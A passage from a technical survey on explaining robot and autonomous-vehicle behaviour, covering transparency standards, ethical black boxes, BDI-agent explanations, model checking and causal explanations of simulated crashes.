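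A product can comply by reaching level 1 for a single group, so "compliant with IEEE 7001" means little unless the maker lists the level for each group. The levels also describe features, not the quality of the answers. A robot with a "why" button has the feature that users' level 3 requires, but someone still has to test whether its answers are faithful. Users' level 4 corresponds to the hypothetical questions that Wachowiak's participants rated most important. In 2021, Winfield and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 beyond the state of the art in robotics.

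Winfield and colleagues apply the scale to a fictional vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals. Its maker chooses level 3 for investigators and leaves out the reasons for decisions, because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. Level 3 would be a poor choice for the delivery robot. The log would contain the decision "stop", but not the rule or the 35% rating that triggered it, and an investigator can't guess the output of a learned classifier.

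### The ethical black box

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an equivalent of the aircraft flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) included the proposal and left several questions open: which data to record, how often, over what period, and how to protect privacy. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, took up the first of these in a draft standard for robots that interact with people. Its fields cover:

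- the robot's name, version, serial number, manufacturer and operator, and a responsible person's contact details
- the number of stored records, and the dates and times of the oldest and newest
- the commanded and the actual position of each motor or other actuator
- readings from touch, infrared, line-following, motion and temperature sensors
- sound clips and camera frames
- text commands to the robot and its replies
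- a code for each decision, with the reason
- battery level, wireless signal and any fields the manufacturer adds

Most of this describes states, and only the decision field explains actions. In the corridor, it might read "stop: person at least 20% likely within 2 m". The draft makes that field optional. In each operational record, it requires only the header, the robot's clock time and a checksum, which helps to detect corrupted data. A robot's recorder could therefore meet the draft's requirements without helping to explain anything.

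The draft allows data to flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. It also suggests using the recorder to answer users' why-questions. According to a footnote, the robot's control system would then have to read from the recorder, which breaks the one-way rule. A separate program with access to a copy of the data might avoid the conflict.

When the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) reports that a flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, whereas a car's event data recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds. If the hospital robot kept 24 hours of records and the porter reported the bump two days later, the record of it would already be overwritten, unless the contact had triggered the robot to save a copy.

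More recent designs routinely record reasons. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) presents TRACE, which stores the sensor evidence for each object, the robot's beliefs, the alternatives, the rationale for its choice and the conditions that would have changed it. In a simulated warehouse, a robot stopped 1.5 metres from a worker. The record included a collision risk of 0.70 and the conditions that would have changed the choice: the robot would have slowed down instead if the distance had been 2 metres or more, and carried on if the risk had been below 0.2.

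Temel reports that 98.1% of decisions were reconstructable over 500 simulated decision cycles. A decision counts as reconstructable if the log contains an action, alternatives and a rationale, so the score measures whether the record is complete, not whether the rationale is true. Temel also set the rates at which the simulated logging failed. The result is also hard to interpret because the paper counts 23 of the 500 records as incomplete, which would give 95.4%.

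The parties to a dispute may also distrust the log. After the corridor collision, the hospital, the robot's maker and their insurers could all gain from a missing entry. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) argues that ordinary debugging logs do not establish who wrote an entry, in what order the entries came or whether any are missing. In its system, each machine or program signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. The system then seals batches of messages with a cryptographic code that every party holds, so that they can detect later tampering. A signature proves who sent a message but not that its content was correct, and the log does not capture anything that influenced the robots outside the recorded channel.

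### Four explanations of one stop

With a record that includes reasons, the hospital can explain the corridor event to four people. The robot's screen shows the nurse this:

> This robot stopped because there may be a person on the floor ahead. Please check. A bump from behind has locked the brakes, and a technician must release them. If the blood samples on board are urgent, please take them by hand.

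The message omits the 35%, but "may be" keeps the uncertainty. The goal appears only because it bears on what the nurse might do.

The technician needs the faults and the mode:

> The front camera's contrast has been below its limit since 14:12. The operating mode is reduced speed, at 0.8 m/s. Rear contact locked the brakes at 14:32:07.9. The laser scanner and drive motors are normal. Lens cleaning, a rear panel inspection and a camera test are needed before release.

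The investigator gets a timeline with the reasons:

> 14:32:05.0: The robot was moving at 0.8 m/s and detected a shape 3.0 m away, with a 10% probability of being a person.
> 14:32:06.5: The shape was 1.8 m away and the probability was 35%, which met the stop rule (at least 20% within 2 m). The robot rejected passing on the left because the gap was 0.7 m and it needed 0.9 m. A bed was 1.2 m behind the robot and getting closer, but the stop rule does not use the rear sensor.
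> 14:32:07.1: The robot was stationary. It had not commanded a rear warning signal.
> 14:32:07.9: The robot registered contact from behind.

The timeline explains the braking but does not show that the blurry lens raised the rating from 10% to 35%. To test that, the investigator could photograph the same bag through a clean lens from the same spot and run the classifier on the new image.

The certifier is less concerned with this bag than with every future stop:

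> The robot stops for any shape within 2 m that is at least 20% likely to be a person. In trials it made 2 needless stops per 100 km with a clean camera and 15 with a blurry one. The safety case treats needless stops as harmless, but this collision contradicts that claim. The maker proposes a rear brake light and a limit on driving with a blurry camera.

The figures for needless stops come from trials, because a record of a single event can't supply them. The other three explanations draw on the same event record, so an investigator can check the nurse's message against the timeline.

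### What detail costs

None of these texts could have helped the porter, who had 1.4 seconds between the brake command and the collision. The nurse's message takes ten seconds to read at about four words a second. Only a brake light or a tone would have been a useful explanation. Luckcuck and colleagues accept that a system may need to give less detail in an emergency, and they warn that even in normal operation too much information could delay an operator's own decision at a critical time. Wang's ratings suggest that irrelevant detail also makes an explanation less useful to people with time to read it, though the drop from 4.38 to 4.06 was small.

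Storing the detail is expensive in a large fleet. Temel estimates that a robot making ten decisions a second would produce 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes of full records a day. Six months of records for 100,000 robots would exceed 30 petabytes (30 million gigabytes). Temel proposes keeping everything for 24 hours, then keeping complete records only for flagged decisions and summaries of the rest. This works if the system flags the right events. A needless stop without a collision might look routine, although a run of them would have warned the hospital about the camera.

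Protecting privacy can make an investigation harder. In a hospital, the black box's camera frames and sound clips would capture patients and staff, so the fictional cleaning robot's log excludes all personal data. But without the frame from 14:32:06.5, the investigator can only approximate the image that the classifier received. The hospital could reduce the intrusion, though not eliminate it, by keeping frames only from the seconds around a stop and restricting who may open them.

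Makers have reasons to withhold details. The stopping threshold and the classifier's design may be trade secrets, and anyone who knows the threshold could use it to block the robot on purpose. Winfield and colleagues note that withholding information is often a first line of defence in security. The nurse doesn't need the threshold, but the certifier cannot judge the stopping rule without it, so the maker would have to disclose it to the certifier in confidence.

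## How can a robot that follows explicit goals and rules explain itself?

If programmers write a robot's goals and rules as explicit statements, an explainer can look up the reason for an action instead of inferring it from inputs and outputs. The best-studied design of this kind is the BDI agent, a program that chooses actions based on its beliefs, desires and intentions. These technical terms don't imply that the program has a mind. A belief is a statement that the program stores and treats as true, a desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal it is currently pursuing, usually with a chosen plan.

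### From a sensor reading to a recorded reason

The rover that Luckcuck and colleagues describe patrols waypoints in a nuclear waste store and takes radiation readings near steel drums. In one of their examples it sets off from Waypoint A towards Waypoint B, detects an obstacle and drives to Waypoint C instead. Koeman and colleagues set out the cycle that an agent repeats in Gwendolen, a BDI programming language. Applied to the detour, it would run roughly like this:

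1. Software turns raw sensor data into the statement "obstacle between A and B", and the agent adds it to its beliefs.
2. The new belief creates an event that needs a response, which joins a queue of unfinished tasks.
3. The agent takes a task from the queue and searches its library for plans that fit. Each plan has a triggering event, a guard (a condition that must follow from the agent's beliefs and goals) and a list of steps.
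4. The agent selects a plan whose guard is true.
5. It carries out the next step, such as driving to C, and reads its sensors again.

The program logs these events as it runs. A simplified trace of the detour might contain:

| Event | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Action: drive towards B |
| 2 | Perception: obstacle between A and B |
| 3 | Belief added: the route to B is blocked |
| 4 | Guard true: the route to B is blocked and C is unvisited |
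| 5 | Plan selected: abandon B and go to C |
| 6 | Action: drive towards C |

To answer "Why did you drive to C?", the explainer starts at event 6 and works backwards, using a fixed rule for each type of event. For an action, it finds the most recently selected plan that contained the action (event 5). For a plan, it finds the trigger and the guard (events 3 and 4), and for a belief, it finds the perception that led to it (event 2). An agent can switch between several tasks, so each intention has an ID number, and the explainer follows only events with the same number.

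By default the answer stops at the reason for choosing the plan, but a user can click on a belief to ask where it came from. For each application, programmers write a dictionary that turns code such as "blocked(a,b)" into ordinary English. Koeman and colleagues built a prototype and tried it on a program that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig. The program's developers thought the explanations would be useful to expert operators, but no operators had tested them.

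An explanation made this way is faithful to the agent's decision because it cites the events that led the program to act, but it can still be incomplete. If the guards for detours to C and D were both true, Gwendolen would by default pick whichever plan came first in the program. The explanation "because the route to B was blocked" would then be true, but it would omit that the agent chose C over D because the plan for C was listed first.

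Koeman's group left such contrastive questions for later. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, answers them by filtering the full explanation. In Winikoff's example an agent wants coffee, which it can get from a kitchen that requires a staff card, from a colleague's office or from a shop. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

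- It had the goal of getting kitchen coffee.
- It owned a card.
- A staff card, its own or a colleague's, was available.
- Ann, whose office has the coffee machine, was out.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

For the question "Why your own card and not a colleague's?", only two parts of the explanation remain: the agent owned a card and preferred to use it. The filter removes goals and conditions that apply equally to both options. When a person doesn't name an alternative, the method keeps every reason that is relevant to at least one feasible alternative. This would often be necessary, since only 28% of the why-questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected stated a contrast.

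Winikoff's method infers preferences from choices. If the agent did not take an available option, the explanation reports that the agent valued it less. This is faithful only if the agent ranks its options, so the method has a different treatment for agents that try plans in a listed order.

Winikoff found some evidence that study participants preferred contrastive answers and trusted the system more after reading them. However, giving explanations had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none.

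### A dry run for the inspector

A trace only helps answer questions about what has already happened. An inspector at the waste store also needs to know whether the rover would break a safety rule if someone told it to. Luckcuck and colleagues imagine the inspector asking "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?" when X is too close to a drum.

The explainer would send the agent the instruction "go to Waypoint X" as a dry run, which tests the decision without moving the rover. The agent would look for a suitable plan and fail to execute it. The explainer would then base its answer on the failed condition, here the minimum distance from a drum. Engineers could ask the same questions in simulation before they connect the agent to a real rover.

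Nobody has yet implemented this proposed architecture. Luckcuck and colleagues wrote the paper in October 2022, and the version they posted online in June 2026 still lists implementation as future work. An ordinary BDI agent would need changes so that the explainer could match a question to a plan and trigger the agent's reasoning.

The design also requires all the robot's information to pass through a "Central Executive", which contains the agent and the explainer. Other components may communicate directly only if they send the Central Executive the same information at the same time. For example, the explainer could not report an emergency stop wired straight to the motors unless the stop also sent a signal to the Central Executive. The design uses neural networks only for narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in camera images.

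### What a model checker can prove

A dry run tests one instruction against the agent's current beliefs. To cover every decision the agent could make, engineers can use a model checker, which searches all possible executions of a program for one that violates a stated property.

Engineers would ideally prove that nothing bad ever happens, which logicians write as □¬bad, where □ means "at every future moment". They can't do this for a robot in the physical world, because no finite model captures that world exactly. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, prove a property of the agent instead: □**B**¬bad, where **B** means "the agent believes". A suitable property for the rover might be:

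□¬(**B** too_close(X) ∧ **I** go_to(X))

Here **I** means "the agent intends", so the formula states that the rover never intends to go to X while it believes X is too close to a drum. The model checker tests this against every combination of perceptions the agent could receive. Ten yes-or-no perceptions give 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations at each step, so the checks can be slow, but they run before the rover goes into use and do not affect its speed.

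The tool Agent Java PathFinder checks the Gwendolen code that the robot will run, not a simplified copy. It can also prove that an agent will respond when it should. In a search-and-rescue example, the property is that if a robot believes it has found a trapped person, it will eventually believe the person is free or intend to free them.

Such a proof could support a claim in a safety case about all of the agent's decisions, but not about their effects. Dennis and colleagues note that an agent's beliefs may be incomplete or incorrect, and the model checker cannot show that those beliefs are true.

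### A faithful report of a false belief

Suppose the rover must stay at least 1 metre from every drum, but its range sensor has drifted and adds 0.5 metres to each reading. The rover stops 0.6 metres from a drum and stores the distance as 1.1 metres. When the inspector asks why it stopped there, it answers that the nearest drum is 1.1 metres away and the limit is 1 metre.

The explanation is faithful, because the stored distance did satisfy the guard. The proved property also holds, because the agent never chose a position it believed was too close. Yet the rover has broken the rule, and the inspector would conclude from the explanation that it hasn't. A dry run would not expose the fault either, because it uses the same beliefs.

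In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues suggest giving the agent a "self model", a description of how each of its parts should behave. If a sensor should report 20 times a second but reports only 10 times, the agent can conclude that the sensor is faulty. Inaccurate readings that arrive on time are harder to detect, although the agent might notice them if the self model also describes what the data should look like. The drifted sensor could pass even that test, because 1.1 metres is an ordinary reading. The inspector would need evidence from outside the agent's beliefs, such as a tape measure or a photograph. Luckcuck and colleagues similarly suggest showing operators an image of any obstacle the rover reports.

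False beliefs can also come from faulty reasoning. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, an unmanned aircraft has to send its status to the ground every second. Its self model defines the antenna as working if it can both send and receive. When the antenna is damaged, a monitoring program concludes that the aircraft can't send. That doesn't follow from the definition because, as Fisher and colleagues note, the antenna may have lost only its ability to receive. If the aircraft made an emergency landing and reported that it couldn't send, the report would accurately describe its reasoning but might be wrong about the antenna.

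### Finding the decisive steps

Some robots learn what to do by trial and error, so they have no library of plans for an explainer to search. In *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots*, Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues (2021) explain such an agent's behaviour by identifying the steps it could hardly have avoided. They describe its task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability *P(s′ | a, s)* that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and rewards.

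Their test agent had to pick up a key, go through a door and reach a goal on a small grid. It had also learned a world model, which predicts the result of each action. To measure the importance of a state *s* on the agent's route, the method does the following:

1. It starts at *s* in the world model and takes several random actions.
2. From wherever that leads, it follows the agent's learned behaviour towards the goal.
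3. It repeats this many times and counts how often the route passes through *s* again.

If 90 of 100 such detours returned to *s*, its importance would be 0.9. This approximates the causal effect of allowing the agent its best action at *s*:

*I(s)* ≈ 1 − *P*(goal reached | *do*(best action at *s* forbidden))

Importance peaked around picking up the key (step 7), passing through the door (steps 14 to 16) and reaching the goal (step 20). To answer a question, the method simulates the route the person expected and reports the first decisive step missing from it. When a person was wrong about where the door was, it reported the step through the door.

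Sakai's group first tested whether the chosen steps were informative by giving new, untrained agents extra rewards for reaching them. The agents learned the route faster with rewards at both the key and the door than with a reward at only one, and further rewards made no significant difference.

The researchers then showed explanations to 60 people. Participants rated the decisive steps above randomly chosen steps on every measure, and found them more succinct than the full route. Their overall ratings correlated strongly with whether they could predict the route (0.74) and hardly at all with brevity (0.08). The decisive steps scored only 3.38 out of 5 for predicting the route, but above 4 for explaining the agent's next action.

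The method needs distinct states and an accurate world model. It also fails where the agent cannot turn back. A car may need to take the right motorway exit to reach its destination, but random driving past the exit rarely leads back to it, so the exit gets a low score. A high score shows that the task requires a step, but not what in the agent's neural network triggered the action.

### HEXAR: one explainer for each component

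Most working robots combine several kinds of software, and one method of explanation may not suit them all. HEXAR, which Love and colleagues presented in January 2026, gives each component its own explainer and uses a selector to choose between them. They tested it on a TIAGo home robot with five components:

| Component | How HEXAR explains it |
|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model reads the instruction, the plan and the status of each step |
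| Navigation | A language model reads filtered logs |
| Speech | A fixed message reports that an utterance ran out of time |
| Asking people for help | A causal model finds a change that would have led to success |
| Pizza recommender | LIME, a method that ranks inputs by influence, finds the ingredient that mattered most |

The selector first checks whether the plan was invalid or a step failed. If so, it uses the explainer for that component. Otherwise, a language model picks the explainer that best fits the question.

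Love and colleagues staged 20 situations, such as blocking the robot's path or leaving it plugged into its charger. They created three versions of each situation and asked three questions about each version, for a total of 180 cases. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that read all the logs, and with a version of HEXAR that ran all five explainers and merged their answers.

| | HEXAR | Single language model | All explainers merged |
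|---|---|---|---|
| Named the root cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Included a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Named the cause with no false statement | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 1.73 s | 7.86 s | 10.05 s |

When the robot was plugged in, HEXAR's explanation was that charging had disabled navigation. The merged version gave the same cause but also reported a nonexistent fault in the plan. HEXAR's selector chose the wrong explainer only once, when a user asked why the robot hadn't gone to the living room. The planner had left out that trip, but the selector passed the question to the navigation explainer, which lacked the information to answer it.

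These scores are better evidence of faithfulness than user ratings, because the researchers had set up most of the faults and knew the true causes. Three of them graded the answers without knowing which system had produced each one. The test favoured HEXAR, though, because each situation belonged to one component that already had an explainer. A fault that spreads, such as a dirty camera that makes the robot misjudge its position and then plan a bad route, would be harder to assign to one component. All three systems used a language model small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card, and a stronger model might make fewer mistakes with the full logs.

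### Readable rules for a car's actions

*Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022), an Oxford thesis from the SAX project, explains driving with decision trees, whose rules a person can read. The data came from 9.5 hours of video of a driving instructor at the wheel in London. A random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) takes descriptions of the traffic, the traffic lights and the car's next planned move, and predicts whether the car will stop, move, or change lane to the left or right.

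To explain a prediction, the algorithm takes the trees that voted for it and selects the one whose rules use the features most common among those trees. It follows that tree's branches to the prediction and merges overlapping conditions, so "below 50" and "below 10" become "below 10". It then keeps the conditions that contributed most and puts them into a sentence.

To answer a what-if question, the algorithm finds the nearest branch that ends in a different action and reverses the condition where the two paths separate. Omeiza checked one such answer on a similar model that scores collision risk. The model gave a risk of 0.49, and the explanation's conditions for a risk below 0.3 included the other vehicle moving faster than 6.8 metres per second. When Omeiza set the speed to 7 metres per second, the risk fell to 0.26.

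Each explanation of a driving action also has an uncertainty score, the entropy *H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*, where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of training examples at the end of the branch that belong to action *i*. If eight of ten examples were stops and two were moves, *H* would be 0.72, and if all ten were stops it would be 0.

The forest predicted the right action in 75% of test cases. Twenty licensed drivers judged the explanations for 12 short clips. On average, 14 of the 20 rated an explanation of a stop as correct, but only about 2 did so for an explanation of a change to the right-hand lane, an action with fewer training examples. Omeiza also played generated explanations to passengers in a driving simulator.

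Anyone can trace how the algorithm got from the forest to the sentence, but the forest is only a proxy for whatever drives the car. Omeiza calls the explanations "approximate" and accepts that they may not be faithful. In a quarter of the test cases, the forest predicted an action that the car did not take, so any explanation would have been for the wrong action. Also, a person drove the car in this dataset. If a neural network were driving, engineers would have to test the reasons on the network itself.

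## How can a crash be explained when the controller is a neural network?

A neural network that steers a car has no plans or rules for an explainer to look up, and a simpler model that imitates the network may give the wrong reasons. Engineers can instead rerun the network on a slightly different scene and see whether it does the same thing. If a simulated car crashes among fifteen obstacles but not after engineers remove two of them, those two had something to do with the crash. Working out their role takes some care, because when one obstacle is removed, another can still cause a crash.

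### Removing one object at a time

A quick way to look for an explanation is to read the network's attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the input feeds into the output. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested this method on PlanT 2.0, a network that plans a car's speed and path from a list of nearby objects. They deleted one object at a time from each of more than 80,000 scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. They counted an object as relevant if deleting it changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second or moved the planned path by more than 1.5 metres on average. They ignored smaller changes because listing the same objects in a different order can alter the plan by almost as much as these thresholds.

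On straight single-lane roads with one relevant object, the attention weights identified it 98.3% of the time at their most inclusive setting. When two objects were relevant, they identified slightly less than half of the relevant objects. At one junction, they singled out a car ahead that was leaving and missed a vehicle crossing the planned path, so an explanation based on the weights would have named the wrong vehicle.

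Deleting objects one at a time can also miss relevant objects. Suppose two traffic cones stand side by side in the car's lane, and either one alone would make the car brake. Deleting either cone leaves the plan unchanged because the other is still there, so the test counts neither as relevant.

### Two arsonists and one fire

Philosophers call an outcome over-determined when it has two or more causes and each would have been enough on its own. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, illustrate this with two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest when one match would have been enough to burn it. If either arsonist had stayed home, the forest would still have burned, so the test "would it have happened anyway?" implies that neither of them caused the fire.

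The theory of actual causality, which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed, handles such cases. Investigators can use it to look back at a single event, whereas most causal statistics use many past cases to predict future ones. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, use a version in which a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

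- The facts and the outcome both occurred.
- Changing those facts, and nothing else, changes the outcome.
- No smaller part of the set would do the same.

The two matches together meet all three conditions, so the pair is an actual cause of the fire, and each match is part of that cause.

Researchers had applied the theory to image classifiers before Elimelech's group used it to explain failures of machines that move. The group's example is a car in LiteRacer, a simple simulator with round obstacles on a track. A neural network steers the car using scans from a simulated laser sensor. According to *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024), the network learned by trial and error over many simulated drives. Engineers only need to be able to run the network to use the method, so it would also work on a network whose supplier keeps the design secret.

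### Sufficient and necessary explanations

Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, distinguish two kinds of explanation for a crash:

- A **sufficient explanation** is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all the others are absent.
- A **necessary explanation** is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the full scene changes the outcome.

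"Minimal" means no smaller part of the set would do the same. A crash can have several explanations of either kind, and some may contain fewer obstacles than others.

To write this formally, give each obstacle in a crash scene *s* a switch that is 1 if the obstacle is present and 0 if it is absent. The context *u*<sub>1</sub> sets every switch to 1, which is the original scene, and *u*<sub>0</sub> sets every switch to 0, which is the empty track. Each run also has a status: 1 if the car finishes the course, or −*i* if it crashes into or close to obstacle *i*. The variable *O* is 1 if a new run has the same status as the original and 0 if it does not. The definitions are then:

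- Sufficient: (*M<sub>s</sub>*, *u*<sub>0</sub>) ⊨ [*V*<sub>suf</sub> ← 1](*O* = 1), and no strict subset of *V*<sub>suf</sub> satisfies this.
- Necessary: (*M<sub>s</sub>*, *u*<sub>1</sub>) ⊨ [*V*<sub>nec</sub> ← 0](*O* = 0), and no strict subset of *V*<sub>nec</sub> satisfies this.

*M<sub>s</sub>* is the causal model, here the simulator with the switches attached. The square brackets contain the change the engineer makes, and ⊨ means that the statement after it is true in that setting. In words, the same crash happens if the engineer starts with an empty track and puts back the obstacles in *V*<sub>suf</sub>. It does not happen if the engineer starts with the full scene and removes the obstacles in *V*<sub>nec</sub>.

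In the example that Yaacov and colleagues work through, the car crashes into obstacle 6:

| Obstacles on the track | Result |
|---|---|
| All | Crash into 6 |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Same crash |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Same crash |
| All except 3 | Same crash |
| All except 1 | Same crash |
| All except 1 and 3 | Changed outcome |
| Only 1 and 3 | Not the same crash |

Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 form a sufficient explanation, and so do 1, 5 and 6. As with the two arsonists, either obstacle 1 or obstacle 3 is enough to cause the crash when 5 and 6 are present. Together, 1 and 3 form a necessary explanation, although they could not cause this crash by themselves. Removing obstacle 6 would also change the outcome, but only because it is the obstacle the car hit.

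An engineer who knew only that obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were sufficient for the crash might move obstacle 3 and expect to prevent it, but the crash would still happen. Even an engineer who knew both sufficient explanations couldn't be sure that removing obstacle 5, which is in both, would prevent the crash, because there could be another sufficient set without it. The engineer would have to run the simulation to find out.

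With a sufficient explanation, an engineer can keep obstacles 3, 5 and 6 in place, rearrange the rest and look for more crashes of the same type. This is useful when a well-trained network rarely crashes, and the new scenes can later be used to test a retrained network. A necessary explanation shows what would have had to be different to prevent this crash.

Sufficient explanations also tend to be short. When Elimelech and colleagues explained 32 simulated crashes, the median explanation contained two obstacles in scenes with six, and three in scenes with fifteen. Their explanations included only obstacles that the car had observed, since an obstacle it had not yet reached can't have influenced its behavior.

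### Scoring the obstacles

Fifteen obstacles have 32,768 possible subsets, and nineteen have more than half a million, so testing them all would take too long. Yaacov and colleagues narrow the search by scoring each obstacle's responsibility:

responsibility of obstacle *i* = 1 / |*V*<sub>nec</sub>|

Here *V*<sub>nec</sub> is the smallest necessary explanation that contains obstacle *i*, and |*V*<sub>nec</sub>| is the number of obstacles in it. In the example, obstacle 6 scores 1, and obstacles 1 and 3 each score ½. An obstacle in no necessary explanation scores 0. The score does not measure blame, so a legally parked car could score 1 in a crash that was entirely the controller's fault.

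Exact scores would take as long to compute as the explanations themselves, so the algorithm estimates them from a sample:

1. Run the crash scene and note the outcome and the obstacles that the car observed.
2. Remove random sets of these obstacles, running the simulation once for each set. Yaacov and colleagues used 50 sets.
3. Keep the sets whose removal changed the outcome, and discard any that contain a smaller set that also did so.
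4. Give each obstacle a score of 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining set that contains it.
5. Rank the obstacles by score. Remove the top one, then the top two, and so on until the outcome changes.
6. Test subsets of the removed obstacles to find a smaller set that still changes the outcome.

Poor estimates slow the search but do not make the answer wrong, because the last two steps check every candidate by running the controller itself. The algorithm always finds a necessary explanation if removing every removable obstacle changes the outcome. The outcome might not change if engineers had to leave obstacle 6 in place and the car hit it even on an otherwise empty track.

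### How many simulations the search needs

Yaacov and colleagues tested the algorithm in LiteRacer and in MetaDrive, a more detailed driving simulator, using the neural controller that comes with each. They built twelve track configurations in LiteRacer and three in MetaDrive and collected 100 failing scenes for each, with 15 to 19 obstacles per scene. They barred the algorithm from removing the obstacle the car had hit, which forced it to find less obvious explanations.

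They compared it with an exhaustive search that tries single obstacles, then pairs, then triples, until the outcome changes. The guided search needed fewer simulation runs in every setting, but the saving varied widely:

| Track and number of obstacles | Exhaustive | Guided | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer, long wide track with lane shifts, 15 | 161 | 52 | 68% |
| LiteRacer, short narrow winding track, 15 | 442 | 161 | 64% |
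| LiteRacer, short narrow track with straights and bends, 19 | 3,169 | 2,305 | 27% |
| MetaDrive, straight road, 17 | 1,601 | 1,213 | 24% |
| MetaDrive, curved road, 19 | 340 | 324 | 5% |

In the best of these cases, the sample took 50 of the 52 runs, and the ranking led to an explanation in the other two. On the curved MetaDrive road, sampling took nearly as many runs as it saved. In a related experiment, 400 MetaDrive runs took about 7 to 15 minutes.

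The ranking may help less in some scenes because the score is coarse and can be the same for several obstacles. In work on continuous inputs, Yaacov and colleagues describe a crash in which removing any one of five obstacles changes the outcome, so all five score 1, although only three (7, 8 and 9) belong to the sufficient explanation. They then moved obstacles instead of removing them, and replaced the score with 1 / (1 + *d*), where *d* is the smallest change in the obstacles' positions that alters the outcome. Obstacle 8 scored 0.90 and obstacle 0 scored 0.36, which correspond to distances of about 0.11 and 1.78. The three obstacles in the sufficient explanation now ranked highest. In tests with 10 to 14 obstacles, finding sufficient explanations took fewer runs with this score than with the original one.

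### Finding a nearby scene without the crash

An engineer may also want to know how little the scene would have to change for the car to avoid the crash. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) describes DeCaF, a debugging tool that answers this kind of question for simulated machines such as gearboxes and cruise controls. DeCaF collects runs that passed and failed, and trains a simpler model to predict which inputs will pass. It uses this model to look for a passing input close to the failing one, then checks the result in the simulator.

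In one example, a simulated engine exceeded its limit of 4,750 revolutions per minute within 10 seconds. DeCaF's solution changed the throttle during the first 7 seconds and again at about 36 seconds, and changed the brake between 17 and 33 seconds. If the limit applies only to the first 10 seconds, the later changes can't have prevented the failure, and an engineer who read all the changes as an explanation would be misled.

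Yaacov and colleagues compared DeCaF with their own method and with random search, giving each the same number of simulation runs. Their method spent a third of its runs finding necessary explanations, then moved only the obstacles in one of those explanations. Random search could move any obstacle. The table shows how often each method avoided the original crash in MetaDrive with 100 runs, averaged over the five obstacle counts:

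| Road | Necessary explanations | DeCaF | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved | 87% | 59% | 74% |
| Straight | 74% | 27% | 38% |
| Mixed | 80% | 54% | 60% |

On LiteRacer, which was easier, the necessary-explanation method and random search avoided the crash every time with 400 runs, while DeCaF sometimes failed. The necessary-explanation method also stayed closest to the original scene in almost every setting. On the short winding track with 15 obstacles, for example, its average distance from the original was 0.25, against 0.38 for DeCaF and 0.58 for random search.

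These results support restricting the search to obstacles known to matter, but they are weaker evidence against DeCaF in general. In the tests by Ghazal and colleagues, DeCaF's best configuration repaired 82% of failures on average, while random search with the same predictive model repaired 55%. Random search did better than DeCaF in the tests by Yaacov's group, but the task was different, and DeCaF had at most a few hundred runs to learn how a neural controller reacts to 15 or more obstacles.

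### When the simulator and the car disagree

All these crashes happened in simulation. To explain a real one, investigators would have to rebuild the scene from the car's event record and check that the simulated car crashes in the same way before they removed anything.

The simulated car may not crash at all. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small physical car around indoor tracks and repeated the tests in a simulator built to match. One driving system was modular, with separate software for detecting obstacles and planning a route. The other was end-to-end, meaning that a single neural network turned camera images into driving commands. The researchers also tested mixed reality, in which the real car drives while software inserts virtual objects into its sensor data. The table shows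 failed runs:

| System and test | Real | Simulated | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, difficult layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, difficult layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Investigators using the simulator would have had no failure to explain in the test of the modular system or the test in the unfamiliar room. In the test of the end-to-end system on the difficult layout, they could have correctly explained a simulated failure that the real car did not have. Mixed reality matched the number of real failures in all three tests. Engineers could perhaps use it to delete virtual obstacles while a real car drives, but hundreds of physical runs would take far longer than hundreds of simulated ones.

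How much the mismatch matters depends on what caused the crash. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed testing experts at nine companies for *In the Driver's Seat*. One expert said that simulation may be enough to test some software behaviour but cannot expose hardware failures or delays. Investigators using simulation might therefore learn why a planner chose the wrong gap in traffic but miss that a brake responded late.

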